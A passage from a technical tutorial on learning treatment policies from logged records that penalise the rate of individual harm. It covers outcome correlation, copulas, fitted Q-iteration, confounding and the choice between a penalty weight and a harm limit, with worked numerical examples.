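| Independence | 0.15 |
| Treatment never harms anyone | 0 |

Some researchers have made the last of these assumptions, known as monotonicity, but doing so presupposes an answer to the question a harm penalty is meant to address.

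An upper bound on ρ can show that a treatment harms some people even when its average effect is positive. Wu, Ding and colleagues prove that the harm rate of such a treatment is above zero whenever ρ is below √(1/OR), where OR is the odds ratio, the odds of success with treatment divided by the odds without it. In the example, the odds ratio is 2.33 and the threshold is 0.65. If the odds ratio is only 1.01, the threshold is 0.995, so a treatment that barely raises the success rate harms somebody unless the two outcomes are almost perfectly correlated.

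Wu, Ding and colleagues regard a positive correlation as a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's underlying health affects the outcome under either treatment. A frail patient, for example, is likely to do badly with or without the drug. In their work on treatment rules, Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning to treat μ0(1 − μ1), the harm rate under independence, as a worst case. If the correlation is zero or positive, the true harm rate can't be higher than this, so a rule based on it is cautious.

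The assumption fails when the treatment helps people who would do badly without it and harms those who would do well. Compulsory job counselling, for example, might help jobseekers who have no plan but take time away from those already applying for jobs. Mueller and Pearl's drug example follows the same pattern among the men. No man would recover both with and without the drug, so the correlation is about −0.5, and assuming independence would give a harm rate of 11% instead of the true 21%. Among the women, whose trial results are identical to the men's, the correlation is about +0.5 and nobody is harmed.

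The relevant correlation is also the one that remains among people with the same recorded features. If an archive records age, diagnosis and severity in detail, those features already account for much of what makes both outcomes good or both bad. The unrecorded differences might mostly be in how people respond to the treatment, for example because of an allergy, and these need not produce a positive correlation.

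Assuming independence can overstate harm as easily as understate it. Wu, Ding and colleagues simulated populations in which an unrecorded variable pushed both potential outcomes in the same direction but didn't affect who received treatment. Where this variable was strongest, the true harm rate was 7.75%, but assuming independence gave 16%. In a milder case, the figures were 9.34% and 14.5%. In both cases, their estimator was accurate for the harm rate implied by whichever ρ they assumed, and its 95% confidence intervals had close to the intended coverage of that rate. But those intervals account only for sampling error, so an interval around 16% can have the intended coverage and still exclude a true harm rate of 7.75%.

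### Outcomes that come in degrees

For outcomes such as a blood count or a test score, a correlation and two averages are no longer enough. Li and colleagues fill the gap with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. To see how it works, replace each outcome by its rank within its own distribution, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of the outcomes that similar people would have under that action. The copula describes how a person's rank under one action relates to their rank under the other. If F and f are the cumulative distribution and density of each outcome given the features, the joint density is

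f(y, y′) = c_ρ(F_a(y), F_a′(y′)) · f_a(y) · f_a′(y′).

The analyst can estimate everything on the right except the copula c_ρ, which they have to assume. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which converts the ranks into scores on a bell curve and gives the two scores a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

If the outcomes themselves are also normal, the harm rate has a simple formula. Let r(x, a) and r(x, a′) be the mean outcomes under the action and the reference action, and let σ_a and σ_a′ be the standard deviations. The individual effect Y(a) − Y(a′) is then normal, with mean δ = r(x, a) − r(x, a′) and variance

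σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′.

Harm means a negative effect, and the probability that a normal variable with this mean and variance falls below zero is

HR = Φ(−δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the harm value, write the effect as δ + σZ, with Z a standard normal variable. A harmed person has Z below −δ/σ and loses −δ − σZ. Averaging this loss over the whole group, with zero for everyone who isn't harmed, gives

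HQ = σφ(δ/σ) − δΦ(−δ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density.

Suppose the mean outcome is 1.0 under the treatment and 0.8 under the reference action, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The average effect is 0.2 whatever the correlation, but the harm varies widely:

| Outcome correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of individual effects | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
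| 0 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the harm rate halves, while the harm value falls to about an eighth because losses become smaller as well as rarer. Getting ρ right is therefore even more important when penalising the harm value than when penalising the harm rate.

At ρ = 1 with equal standard deviations, the treatment has the same effect, δ, on everyone with the same features. The harm rate is then 0 if δ is zero or positive and 1 if it is negative. Since the harm rate depends only on the sign of the average effect, a penalty can't change which groups the best policy treats in a single decision. If the standard deviations differ, individual effects still vary at ρ = 1, and the harm rate can fall between 0 and 1.

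When two actions have equal means, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.5 however small the losses are, unless the individual effects do not vary.

The simple formula requires normal outcomes as well as a Gaussian copula. For the binary example, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 and ρ = 0, it would give a harm rate of 0.38, but the largest value compatible with the data is 0.30. The error arises because many people have the same binary outcome under both actions, whereas continuous outcomes almost never tie. For skewed outcomes, an analyst can keep the Gaussian copula but has to replace the formula with a simulation that draws many pairs of correlated scores, converts them into outcomes using the estimated distributions, and counts how often the treatment does worse.

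The choice of copula can matter more than the choice of ρ. In the normal example, the Gaussian copula gives a harm rate between 0 and 0.42, whatever the correlation. Kallus also derived sharp limits for continuous outcomes that assume no copula, and in this example they run from 0 to about 0.84. The harm rate reaches the upper limit if the 16% of people who do worst under the reference action do best under the treatment, and everyone else is harmed. This pairing leaves the distributions of treated and untreated outcomes unchanged, but no value of ρ in the Gaussian copula produces it.

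### From records to an estimate

Li and colleagues estimate the means and standard deviations from the records and insert them in the Gaussian formula. An analyst can do this in four steps:

1. Regress the recorded outcome on the features and the action. This gives an estimate of the mean r(x, a) for every combination, including actions that a particular person did not receive.
2. Subtract the predicted mean from each recorded outcome, square the difference, and regress the squares on the features and the action. The result is an estimate of the variance σ_a².
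3. Choose a value for ρ and compute the standard deviation of the individual effects.
4. For each record, compute the harm rate of the action taken relative to the reference action. If the person received the reference action, the harm rate is zero.

For sequences of decisions, Li and colleagues assume that the relationship between state, action and mean outcome does not change over time, so records from every step can be used to fit a single regression for the mean.

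In the second step, a flexible regression that fits its training data too closely leaves residuals that are too small, which makes individual outcomes look more predictable than they are. When the average effect is positive, this lowers the estimated harm rate. Computing the residuals on records that the regression has not used is safer. Measurement error has the opposite effect. If a laboratory test is unreliable, its noise adds to the variance, and the formula treats that noise as real differences between people.

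Errors in the means matter more when ρ is high. If the analyst estimates the average effect as 0.1 instead of the true 0.2, the estimated harm rate rises from 0.39 to 0.44 at ρ = 0, but from 0.19 to 0.33 at ρ = 0.9. These errors add to the learned policy's regret.

Because no regression can estimate ρ, Li and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a plausible range of values. The most useful result is often the value of ρ at which the decision changes. In the example with means of 1.0 and 0.8 and a penalty weight of 1, the treatment is preferable only if its harm rate is below 0.2, which requires a ρ above about 0.89. A doctor who can't say whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.5 may still be confident that it is below 0.89.

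Using a single ρ for everyone is convenient, but its value may be impossible for some groups. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 90% in one group. The correlation between the two outcomes can't exceed 0.11 in that group, so setting ρ = 0.5 across the population would make the binary formula give it a negative harm rate. Wu, Ding and colleagues replace negative values with zero and interpret the single ρ as a rough average over groups. When experts can't suggest a range for ρ, the researchers use the values that reproduce the lower and upper limits for the whole population, which leaves the range of possible harm rates as wide as it was originally.

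### What several experiments can add

More people from the same population do not reveal ρ, but experiments in different populations might. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, divide people by how they would fare without treatment. Let p be the share who would succeed with treatment among those who would fail without it, and q the share who would succeed with treatment among those who would also succeed without it. If p and q are the same in every trial, then in each one

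μ1 = p(1 − μ0) + qμ0.

One trial gives μ0 and μ1, and so one equation in two unknowns, p and q. A second trial with a different μ0 gives a second equation. Suppose 50% succeed without treatment and 70% with it in the first trial, and 30% and 66% in the second. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.6 and q = 0.8. Since q = 0.8, treatment harms a fifth of those who would have succeeded without it, so the harm rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 in the first trial and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the second.

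Randomly splitting one large trial into two would not help, because the halves would differ in μ0 only by chance. The estimate is also unstable if the trials are too similar. Had the treated success rate in the second trial been 68% instead of 66%, the estimated harm rate in the first would have been 0.125, and at 64% it would have been 0.075. In Wu and Mao's simulations, with ten trials of 500 people each and untreated success rates from 50% to 80%, the estimate of q still had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and that of p about 7.

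Data from three or more trials can refute the assumption but not prove it. If it holds, a graph of treated against untreated success rates should form a straight line, and Wu and Mao provide a statistical test for departures from that line. Wu and Mao applied the method to trials of chemotherapy for colon cancer, where the average effect varied between trials. Here the assumption is that patients who would have had the same outcome without chemotherapy respond to it in the same way in every trial. They list several reasons why this might fail, including differences in supportive care, in how closely patients follow the treatment, and in how the trials define the outcome.

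Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, apply the same equations within one study, using groups defined by a feature such as weight in place of the separate trials. The feature must predict a person's untreated outcome but, once that outcome is known, give no further information about their treated outcome.

Shahn and Madigan argue that features rarely meet this condition exactly. Suppose a diabetes drug lowers blood sugar, and both excess weight and high blood sugar can cause heart attacks. Among people who would have a heart attack without the drug, the heavier ones may have it because of their weight, while the lighter ones are more likely to have it because of their blood sugar. The drug will then save more of the lighter people, so weight still predicts the treated outcome. A feature could meet the condition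 if the treatment removes its influence altogether. For example, a free travel pass could do this if income affects clinic attendance only through the cost of transport. Shahn and Madigan believe most violations are small, and they provide a way to check how the answer changes with the size of the violation.

Shahn and Madigan's real example was less encouraging. It used a large American field experiment in which letters urging people to vote raised average turnout, and they wanted to know whether the letters had deterred anyone from voting. They split the sample in turn by sex, age and past voting. Each time, the method estimated that more than 100% of the people who would have voted without a letter also voted with one. Adjusting for other features brought the estimate down to exactly 100%, which would mean that the letters deterred nobody. But the usual confidence intervals are invalid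 when an estimate is at the edge of the possible range, and they reported none for this result.

### When the records leave out a common cause

All these methods start from the success rates or mean outcomes under each action. Unmeasured confounding distorts those inputs, so it also distorts the limits and any results from the formulas above.

Suppose half of the patients in an archive are severely ill, but the archive doesn't record severity. Treatment raises survival from 20% to 50% among the severely ill and from 80% to 90% among the rest, and it harms nobody. Overall, survival would be 50% if nobody received treatment and 70% if everyone did. But doctors treat 80% of the severely ill and only 20% of the others, so the archive shows 58% survival among treated patients and 68% among untreated patients. An analyst who trusts these figures will conclude that the treatment harms between 10%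 and 42% of patients.

An unrecorded common cause can also hide harm. Suppose that the treatment instead lowers survival from 40% to 20% among the severely ill and from 90% to 80% among the rest, so it harms at least 15% of all patients. If doctors give it to 20% of the severely ill and 80% of the others, the archive will show 68% survival among treated patients and 50% among untreated ones, which is compatible with the treatment harming no one.

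A sensitivity analysis over ρ doesn't protect against this error. In the archive where the severely ill are more likely to receive treatment, every possible value of ρ gives an estimated harm rate between 10% and 42%, even though the true rate is zero.

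## Adjusting the outcomes and learning the policy

Li and colleagues present their method as two algorithms. The first adjusts the recorded outcomes, and the second learns a policy from the adjusted outcomes exactly as it would from unadjusted ones.

### Subtracting the penalty

The inputs to the first algorithm are the logged data, a reference action a′ and a penalty weight β. For each record, the analyst computes the estimated harm rate, ĤR, as in the previous section, and replaces the recorded outcome with

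R̂_t = Y_t − β · ĤR(X_t; A_t, a′).

The states and actions stay as they were.

In the earlier example, the mean outcome is 1.0 under a treatment and 0.8 under the reference action, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. If the outcome correlation is zero, the harm rate is 0.389. With β = 0.6, the adjustment subtracts 0.6 × 0.389 = 0.233 from the recorded outcome of every treated patient in that state. An outcome of 1.3 becomes 1.067, and one of 0.4 becomes 0.167. Patients who received the reference action keep their recorded outcomes.

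Both treated patients get the same deduction, although the treatment is more likely to have harmed the one who scored 0.4. An analyst could instead calculate each patient's probability of harm from that patient's outcome. But among patients with the same state and action, these probabilities average to the harm rate, so with enough data a method that maximises the average adjusted outcome would learn the same policy either way.

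### The rule for a single decision

If each person faces only one decision, as with the heart catheter, an ordinary regression completes the work. The analyst regresses the adjusted outcome on the features and the action, and then gives each person the action with the highest prediction. With enough data, the prediction for action a is r(x, a) − β · HR(x; a, a′). The prediction for the reference action is simply r(x, a′), because its harm rate is zero. The policy therefore chooses a when

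r(x, a) − r(x, a′) > β · HR(x; a, a′),

which means that the average effect must exceed β times the harm rate. For a binary outcome, this is the condition given earlier, that the benefit rate must exceed (1 + β) times the harm rate.

Wu and colleagues reach the same rule by looking for the policy with the best average outcome among those that keep the harm rate within a limit λ. They prove that this policy follows the rule for a value of β that depends on λ. Their argument also shows that the penalty matters only for groups with a positive average effect and some harm. Treating a group whose average effect is zero or negative gains nothing even without a penalty, and the policy should always treat a group with a positive average effect and no harm. If treatment has a cost, the analyst subtracts it from the average effect before making the comparison.

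In the example, if the outcome correlation is zero, the policy stops giving the treatment once β passes 0.2 / 0.389, or about 0.51. If the correlation is 0.9, the harm rate falls to 0.186 and the threshold rises to about 1.08. An analyst who sets β to 0.8 will therefore withhold the treatment if they assume no correlation and give it if they assume a correlation of 0.9, even though the records are the same.

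Li and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts a multiple of the harm value. In this version, the switch occurs at about 1.03 with no correlation and about 8.8 with a correlation of 0.9.

### Fitted Q-iteration

When actions affect later decisions, the analyst needs to estimate all the consequences of each action. The standard tool is the Q-function, Q(x, a), which is the expected discounted sum of adjusted outcomes for someone who is in state x, receives action a now, and receives the best available action at every later step. The best policy chooses the action with the highest Q in each state.

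One way to estimate such totals is to look for patients whose entire treatment history matches the policy being evaluated. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why this approach needs an enormous amount of data when there are many steps. If the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, only about one patient in a million would have received any particular sequence.

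Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem by breaking each history into single steps. Li and colleagues turn every record into a transition (X, A, R̂, X′), made up of the state, action, adjusted outcome and next state, and pool the transitions from all patients and times. A thousand patients followed for 20 steps provide 20,000 transitions, and a policy can combine steps that no single patient experienced in that order. Pooling works only if the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next, and if the chances of moving from one state to another don't change over time. If a hospital improved its aftercare halfway through the study, the pooled data would describe a mixture of the old and new conditions.

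Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the algorithm in a form that needs only an ordinary regression method:

1. Start with any guess at the Q-function, such as zero everywhere. Call it Q_0.
2. In round k, compute a target for each transition by adding the adjusted outcome to the discounted value of the next state: R̂ + γ · max_b Q_{k−1}(X′, b). The maximum is over all actions b available in the next state.
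3. Regress the targets on the states and actions. The fitted function is Q_k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest value of Q_K. This is called the greedy policy.

With a starting guess of zero, the targets in the first round are just the adjusted outcomes, so the regression is the same as for a single decision. Each later round accounts for one more step than the round before.

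Suppose patients in the earlier example move to a state worth 0.6 after the treatment and to one worth 0.5 after the reference action, and follow-up then ends. Let β be 0.6 and the discount factor γ be 0.9.

| Estimated value in the first state | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 1.0 − 0.233 = 0.767 | 0.767 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.307 |
| Reference action | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25 |

The greedy policy chooses the reference action after one round and the treatment after two. The better next state adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the treatment's total advantage before the penalty, raising it from 0.2 to 0.29. The policy now drops the treatment only when β exceeds 0.29 / 0.389, or about 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold rises from about 1.08 to about 1.56.

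This calculation treats the values of the next states as fixed. In a longer sequence, those values also depend on β because later actions are penalised too, so the analyst has to rerun the algorithm to find the switching point.

The number of rounds matters too. Each round multiplies any error in the starting guess by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 up to 59% of the error can remain after five rounds, but only about 0.5% after 50. Hu and colleagues used 50 rounds in a simulation with this discount factor. Li and colleagues trained a neural network for 50 passes through the data and updated the targets every ten passes. If they did no other training, the targets changed only about five times, and the learned values covered little beyond the first few steps. The policy could still be right if the consequences of each action show up quickly.

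### Why the repetition can fail

In ordinary regression the targets are fixed, but in fitted Q-iteration they come partly from the previous round's fit, so errors can compound. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who showed that the estimates can grow without limit even with infinite data, a perfect fit in every round and a model that can represent the true values.

Suppose, for example, that there are two states and one action, and every outcome is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The analyst models the value of the first state as w and that of the second as 2w, which is correct when w = 0. If both states are equally common in the data, each round of least squares multiplies w by 1.2γ. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 1.08, so any starting guess other than zero moves 8% further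 from zero each round.

To rule this out, theorists usually assume Bellman completeness. If the analyst starts a round with any function the model can represent, the model must also be able to represent the average targets that function produces. According to *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), this roughly ensures that approximation errors do not multiply from one stage to the next. Jiang and Xie point out that switching to a more flexible model can make the problem worse, because the model can then represent new functions whose targets it may not be able to represent.

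Li and colleagues make this assumption for models that are linear in a chosen set of features. A harm penalty makes it harder to satisfy because the features have to capture the harm rate as well as the mean outcome. Starting from zero, the average targets are r(x, a) − β · HR(x; a, a′).

One of the paper's simulations illustrates the difficulty. The mean outcome is linear in the state X, and treatment lowers it by 0.6X. The outcome correlation is assumed to be 1 and both actions have the same amount of noise, so the harm rate jumps from 0 to 1 as X rises past zero. A linear function of X cannot reproduce that jump. The neural network used in the paper can approximate it, but the paper's theorems apply only to linear models. An analyst who wants to keep a linear model could add the estimated harm rate as a feature, since the first stage can supply it for every state and action. That would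 solve the problem in the first round, but not necessarily in later ones.

### Harm that appears only later

Li and colleagues measure harm one step at a time, among people in the same state, so the penalty misses any harm that appears later.

Suppose a drug raises every patient's outcome by 0.2 this month but damages the kidneys of one patient in five, which lowers those patients' outcomes by 1 next month. Nobody's outcome is worse this month, so the harm rate is zero. Next month, the patients with kidney damage start in a worse state, but the harm rate only compares actions for people already in that state, so it shows no harm if nobody takes the drug again.

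The damage lowers the Q-function only as part of an average. The drug's average total effect is 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, which is positive, so the policy prescribes the drug however large β is. A fifth of the patients lose 0.7 each in total, and no penalty applies to that loss.

The policy can also make the opposite mistake and reject an operation that benefits everyone overall. Suppose an operation lowers every patient's outcome by 0.3 this month and raises it by 1 next month. Everyone gains 0.7 in total, but the harm rate this month is 1, so the policy will reject the operation once β exceeds 0.7.

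Li and colleagues also offer a version in which the reference action comes from a reference policy, such as current practice. This doesn't solve the problem, because the reference action is then what current practice would do for a patient in the state that the new policy has led to, and under current practice the patient might never have reached that state.

An outcome that covers a longer period, such as survival over six months instead of this week's blood pressure, would capture more of the delayed damage. But doctors may make several more decisions in those six months, and the outcome will reflect all of them. Measuring harm to the total outcome would mean comparing two entire courses of treatment for the same person. The analyst would need assumptions about how the patient's outcomes and states under one course relate to those under the other at every step, rather than a single correlation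 between two immediate outcomes.

### Mistakes that are easy to make

The easiest mistake to overlook is penalising the outcomes of patients who received the reference action. Their harm rate should be zero, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.5 whenever the outcome correlation is below 1, as it does for any two actions with equal means. At a correlation of 1, the formula divides zero by zero. Li and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, makes no exception for the reference action, so following it literally subtracts β/2 from the outcome of every patient who received that action.

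In the example, this error changes the treatment's advantage from 0.2 − 0.389β to 0.2 + 0.111β, so a larger penalty weight would favour the treatment more strongly. The formula puts an action's harm rate below 0.5 exactly when its average effect is positive. In a single choice between two actions, the faulty penalty would therefore never change the policy, whatever β is. The program would run without any warning, so the analyst has to set these entries to zero explicitly.

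Another problem is that the effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the outcomes. The harm rate always lies between 0 and 1, but outcomes can be in any unit. If the analyst multiplies the outcomes in the example by 100, the harm rate stays at 0.389 and the switching point moves from 0.51 to about 51. A penalty weight of 1 would determine the choice on the original scale but have almost no effect on the new one. Li and colleagues used weights between 0.1 and 1 in their simulations and between 3 and 7 with HIV data, but readers can't tell from these weights which analysis was more cautious.

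Programmers often rescale outcomes to make a neural network easier to train. If they rescale before subtracting the penalty, they must also rescale β. Subtracting a constant from every outcome is riskier. Suppose follow-up ends when a patient dies and everything afterwards counts as zero. Centring the outcomes on zero gives months of below-average health a negative value, so the algorithm could rank an early death above a long illness.

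Harm estimates are also least reliable for actions that are rare in the records. Suppose only ten patients in the example's state received the treatment. Even if the analyst knows the reference mean exactly, the treatment mean has a standard error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. If the estimated treatment mean is one standard error too low, the estimated harm rate is 0.48 and the policy drops the treatment once β passes 0.09. If it is one standard error too high, the estimated harm rate is 0.31 and the policy keeps the treatment until β passes 1.17.

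An overestimated mean makes the average effect look larger and the harm rate look smaller. Fitted Q-iteration can then spread the error, because the maximum in its targets tends to select actions with overestimated values. This raises the estimated value of every earlier state that leads to them.

A rare reference action causes even wider problems. If doctors treated almost everyone in some state, the harm rates of all the treatments in that state depend on the few untreated patients. Li and colleagues' theory assumes that the error in the harm rate is small for every state and action, and that the logged data cover all the features the model relies on. Both assumptions are doubtful for an action that doctors usually avoided. Before learning a policy, an analyst can count how often each action occurs among similar patients and exclude actions with too few records.

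### Sample splitting

If an analyst estimates harm rates from a set of records and then adjusts the outcomes in the same records, chance affects the adjusted outcomes twice. For example, if ten treated patients do well by chance, the model will underestimate the treatment's harm rate, and the analyst will subtract too small a penalty from outcomes that were already unusually high.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by sample splitting, in their method for single decisions:

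1. Divide the people at random into K equal groups.
2. For each group, estimate the average effect and the harm rate from the people in the other groups, and use these models to predict both quantities for the people left out.
3. Find the penalty weight at which the predicted harm rate of the policy in that group equals the harm limit.
4. Treat the people in the group whose predicted average effect exceeds the penalty weight times their predicted harm rate.

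For new patients, they fit the models to all the existing records. They say they split the records mainly for a theoretical reason, which is that splitting lets an analyst use flexible regression methods without the restrictions on complexity that the proofs would otherwise need. Rare actions are still just as rare after splitting, and each model has slightly fewer records to learn from.

Li and colleagues' first algorithm does not include this step, but an analyst could add it. The data should then be split by patient, keeping each person's visits in the same group. Otherwise a model could learn from a patient's March visit and predict the harm rate for their April visit, and the two visits may be almost identical.

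Their second algorithm does split the data, but for a different purpose. It divides the transitions into K batches and uses a new batch in each round, so that no regression reuses the records that produced the previous estimate of the Q-function. With 20,000 transitions and 50 rounds, each regression uses only 400. Hu and colleagues' version uses all the transitions in every round.

### Does the adjustment work with other learning algorithms?

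Li and colleagues say that analysts can combine their adjustment with a wide range of existing algorithms for logged data, including fitted Q-iteration, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). They are right in the sense that CQL and BCQ can run unchanged, with outcome minus penalty as the new objective. Each adjusted record still consists of a state, an action, a number and a next state, and the average of that number still depends only on the state and action, which is all these two algorithms need. The harm estimates don't depend on the weight β, so an analyst who wants to try a different weight only has to repeat the subtraction and the learning.

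Li and colleagues ran only fitted Q-iteration, and their theorems cover no other algorithm. CQL and BCQ treat actions that are rare in the records differently. CQL adds a term to the regression that lowers their estimated values, while BCQ considers only actions that the logging policy could plausibly have taken. Both methods are useful here because rare actions have the least reliable harm estimates. However, they also pull the policy towards the logged actions, and that pull may be stronger than the harm penalty.

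*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Anqi Li, 2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, algorithms for logged data learned safe and effective policies even when the rewards were all zero or had their signs reversed. The paper's explanation is that pessimism about unfamiliar situations keeps the policy close to the recorded data, which in these benchmarks covered few bad ways of behaving. With data like these, an analyst could subtract a harm penalty from every outcome and end up with almost the same policy. If that policy turned out to be safe, the penalty might not be the reason. Training the same algorithm again with β = 0 would show how much difference the penalty made.

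Staying close to the recorded decisions is also only as safe as those decisions were. If doctors often gave a treatment that harmed a large minority of patients, neither CQL nor BCQ has a separate mechanism for avoiding it. The harm penalty would have to outweigh these methods' tendency to favour common actions, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it can.

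## Setting the penalty weight or the harm limit

A decision-maker can specify how much harm is acceptable by setting either a penalty weight β or a harm limit λ. With a penalty weight, the harm rate is that of whichever policy is best after harm is penalised. With a harm limit, the chosen policy is the one with the best average outcome within that limit. A limit of 0.05, for example, lets a policy harm at most 5% of the population.

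A harm limit is easier to explain to a hospital board than a penalty weight, but the board can't tell from the limit alone how much benefit it is giving up to avoid each harm. The two approaches usually lead to the same policies. They differ when a group of similar people is so large that treating all of them would break the limit and treating none would leave much of it unused.

### Every price has a matching limit

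Write G(π) for the average gain of a policy π over giving everyone the reference action, and H(π) for its harm rate. Suppose π* is the best policy at price β, and π is any policy that causes no more harm than π*. Then:

1. G(π) − βH(π) ≤ G(π*) − βH(π*), because π* is the best policy at this price.
2. Rearranging gives G(π) ≤ G(π*) − β[H(π*) − H(π)].
3. The bracket is zero or positive, so G(π) ≤ G(π*).

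So π* has the best average outcome among all policies that cause no more harm than it does. The same argument works for the harm value, a recorded adverse event, or totals over a sequence of decisions. It also holds if the analyst considers only simple rules that a doctor could apply by hand, as long as π* is the best of those rules. If the harm rates are estimates, the result applies only to estimated harm.

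### Some limits have no matching price

Suppose a population has three groups of equal size. The policy stops treating a group once the penalty weight β exceeds that group's break-even weight, which is its average effect divided by its harm rate.

| Group | Benefit rate | Harm rate | Average effect | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
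| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

As β rises, the best policy therefore passes through four stages:

| Penalty weight β | Groups treated | Average gain | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | A, B and C | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 to 1 | A and B | 0.217 | 0.083 |
| 1 to 9 | A | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| Above 9 | None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the decision-maker sets a limit of 0.05. The harm rate jumps from 0.083 to 0.017 as β passes 1, so none of these policies has a harm rate of exactly 0.05. The only efficient policy that does treats everyone in A and a randomly chosen half of B. Its average gain is 0.183, compared with 0.150 for treating A alone.

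When β is exactly 1, treating all of B, half of B or none of B gives the same penalised score. The half-treatment policy is therefore one of the best policies at that penalty weight, but the score gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing it over the others.

If the decision-maker rules out random treatment, the best policy under a harm limit may not be the best policy for any penalty weight. Suppose that group C had a benefit rate of 0.15 and a harm rate of 0.10. Its average effect would still be 0.05, but its break-even weight would be 0.5. Treating A and C would then harm exactly 5% of the population, with a gain of 0.167, and no other non-random policy within the limit would do better. No value of β produces this policy, because any β low enough to include C also includes B.

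Random treatment would leave half of group B without a treatment that helps them on average, only to keep total harm at 5%. Unlike a lottery for scarce vaccines, it would not be rationing a limited supply. A hospital might prefer to treat A alone, or to raise the limit to 0.083 and treat all of B. It could also look for another recorded feature that separates people in B who are more likely to benefit from those more likely to be harmed.

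### The best policy under a limit

Wu and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, gives the form of the best policy for a single decision. It starts from the harm caused by the policy that is best on average:

E[HR(X) · 1{τ(X) > 0}].

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the three-group example this quantity is 0.167. If λ is at least this large, the limit makes no difference, and the policy that is best on average remains the best. If λ is smaller, Wu and colleagues show that the β in the rule τ(x) > β · HR(x) must solve

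E[HR(X) · 1{τ(X) > β · HR(X)}] = λ.

The left side is the harm rate of the best policy at penalty weight β. Raising β can remove groups from the treated population but never add any, so the harm rate cannot rise. A lower harm limit therefore requires a higher penalty weight.

The equation can have no solution, or many. With three groups, the left side can only be 0.167, 0.083, 0.017 or 0, so no β gives 0.05, while any β between 0.2 and 1 gives 0.083. To analyse their estimator, Wu and colleagues assume that the left side changes smoothly around the solution and isn't flat there, which leaves exactly one solution. This assumption is plausible if the records include finely graded features such as blood pressure, because break-even weights then differ from person to person. It fails if the records only sort people into a few categories.

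Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, give a version that covers both cases. They rank groups by average gain per unit of harm, which is the same as ranking them by break-even weight. Groups that gain without any harm come first. The policy treats groups in this order until the next one would break the limit, and then treats a random fraction of that group. If the limit is high enough, it treats every group with a positive average effect and leaves some of the permitted harm unused. (Their formulas use the largest harm compatible with the data, but the ranking works in the same way for any estimate of harm.)

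The problem resembles filling a bag that has a weight limit. If the goods can be divided, packing those with the highest value per kilo first gives the most valuable load. In the example, moving 0.01 of permitted harm from group A to group B would lose 0.09 of average gain and recover only 0.01.

Ranking people by average effect can give a different order from ranking them by gain per unit of harm. In an example from Scauda and colleagues, changing treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another, so the average effects are 0.50 and 0.40. If the two potential outcomes are independent, the harm rates are 0.0525 and 0.0275, and the gains per unit of harm are about 9.5 and 14.5. Under a harm limit, the second group should therefore get the new treatment first, despite its smaller average effect.

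The outcome correlation ρ does not affect this ranking if outcomes are normally distributed, the standard deviation within each group is the same under both actions, and ρ is the same in every group. Scauda and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, ranking groups by gain per unit of harm value is equivalent to ranking them by average effect divided by standard deviation. The correlation still affects how far down the list the policy can go, because it determines how much of the harm limit each group uses up.

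When there is more than one alternative to the reference action, the best policy may switch people to a milder treatment instead of withholding treatment. Scauda and colleagues give an example in which everyone starts on a treatment that yields 2 for 30% of people and 0 for the rest. A mild alternative yields 1 for everyone, while a strong one yields 2 for 60% and 0 for the rest. The mild treatment gains 0.4 on average over the starting treatment, with a harm value of 0.3. The strong one gains 0.6, but its harm value could be as high as 0.6.

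If the limit on the worst-case harm value is 0.3, giving everyone the mild treatment gains 0.4, while giving half of them the strong treatment gains only 0.3. If a penalty weight β is used instead, the strong treatment is best when β is below about 0.67, the mild one is best between 0.67 and 1.33, and keeping everyone on the status quo is best above that. An analyst who compared only the strong treatment with the status quo would overlook the mild treatment.

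### From weights on benefit and harm to a limit

Some decision-makers will find it easier to say how many people a treatment must help for each person it harms. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, describe such preferences with separate weights. Treating someone whom the treatment helps is worth u_g, treating someone whom it harms costs u_l, and every treatment costs c. With benefit rate B and harm rate H, treating a group is worthwhile if

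u_g · B − u_l · H − c > 0.

Since B equals the average effect τ plus H, dividing by u_g turns this into

τ − (u_l/u_g − 1) · H − c/u_g > 0.

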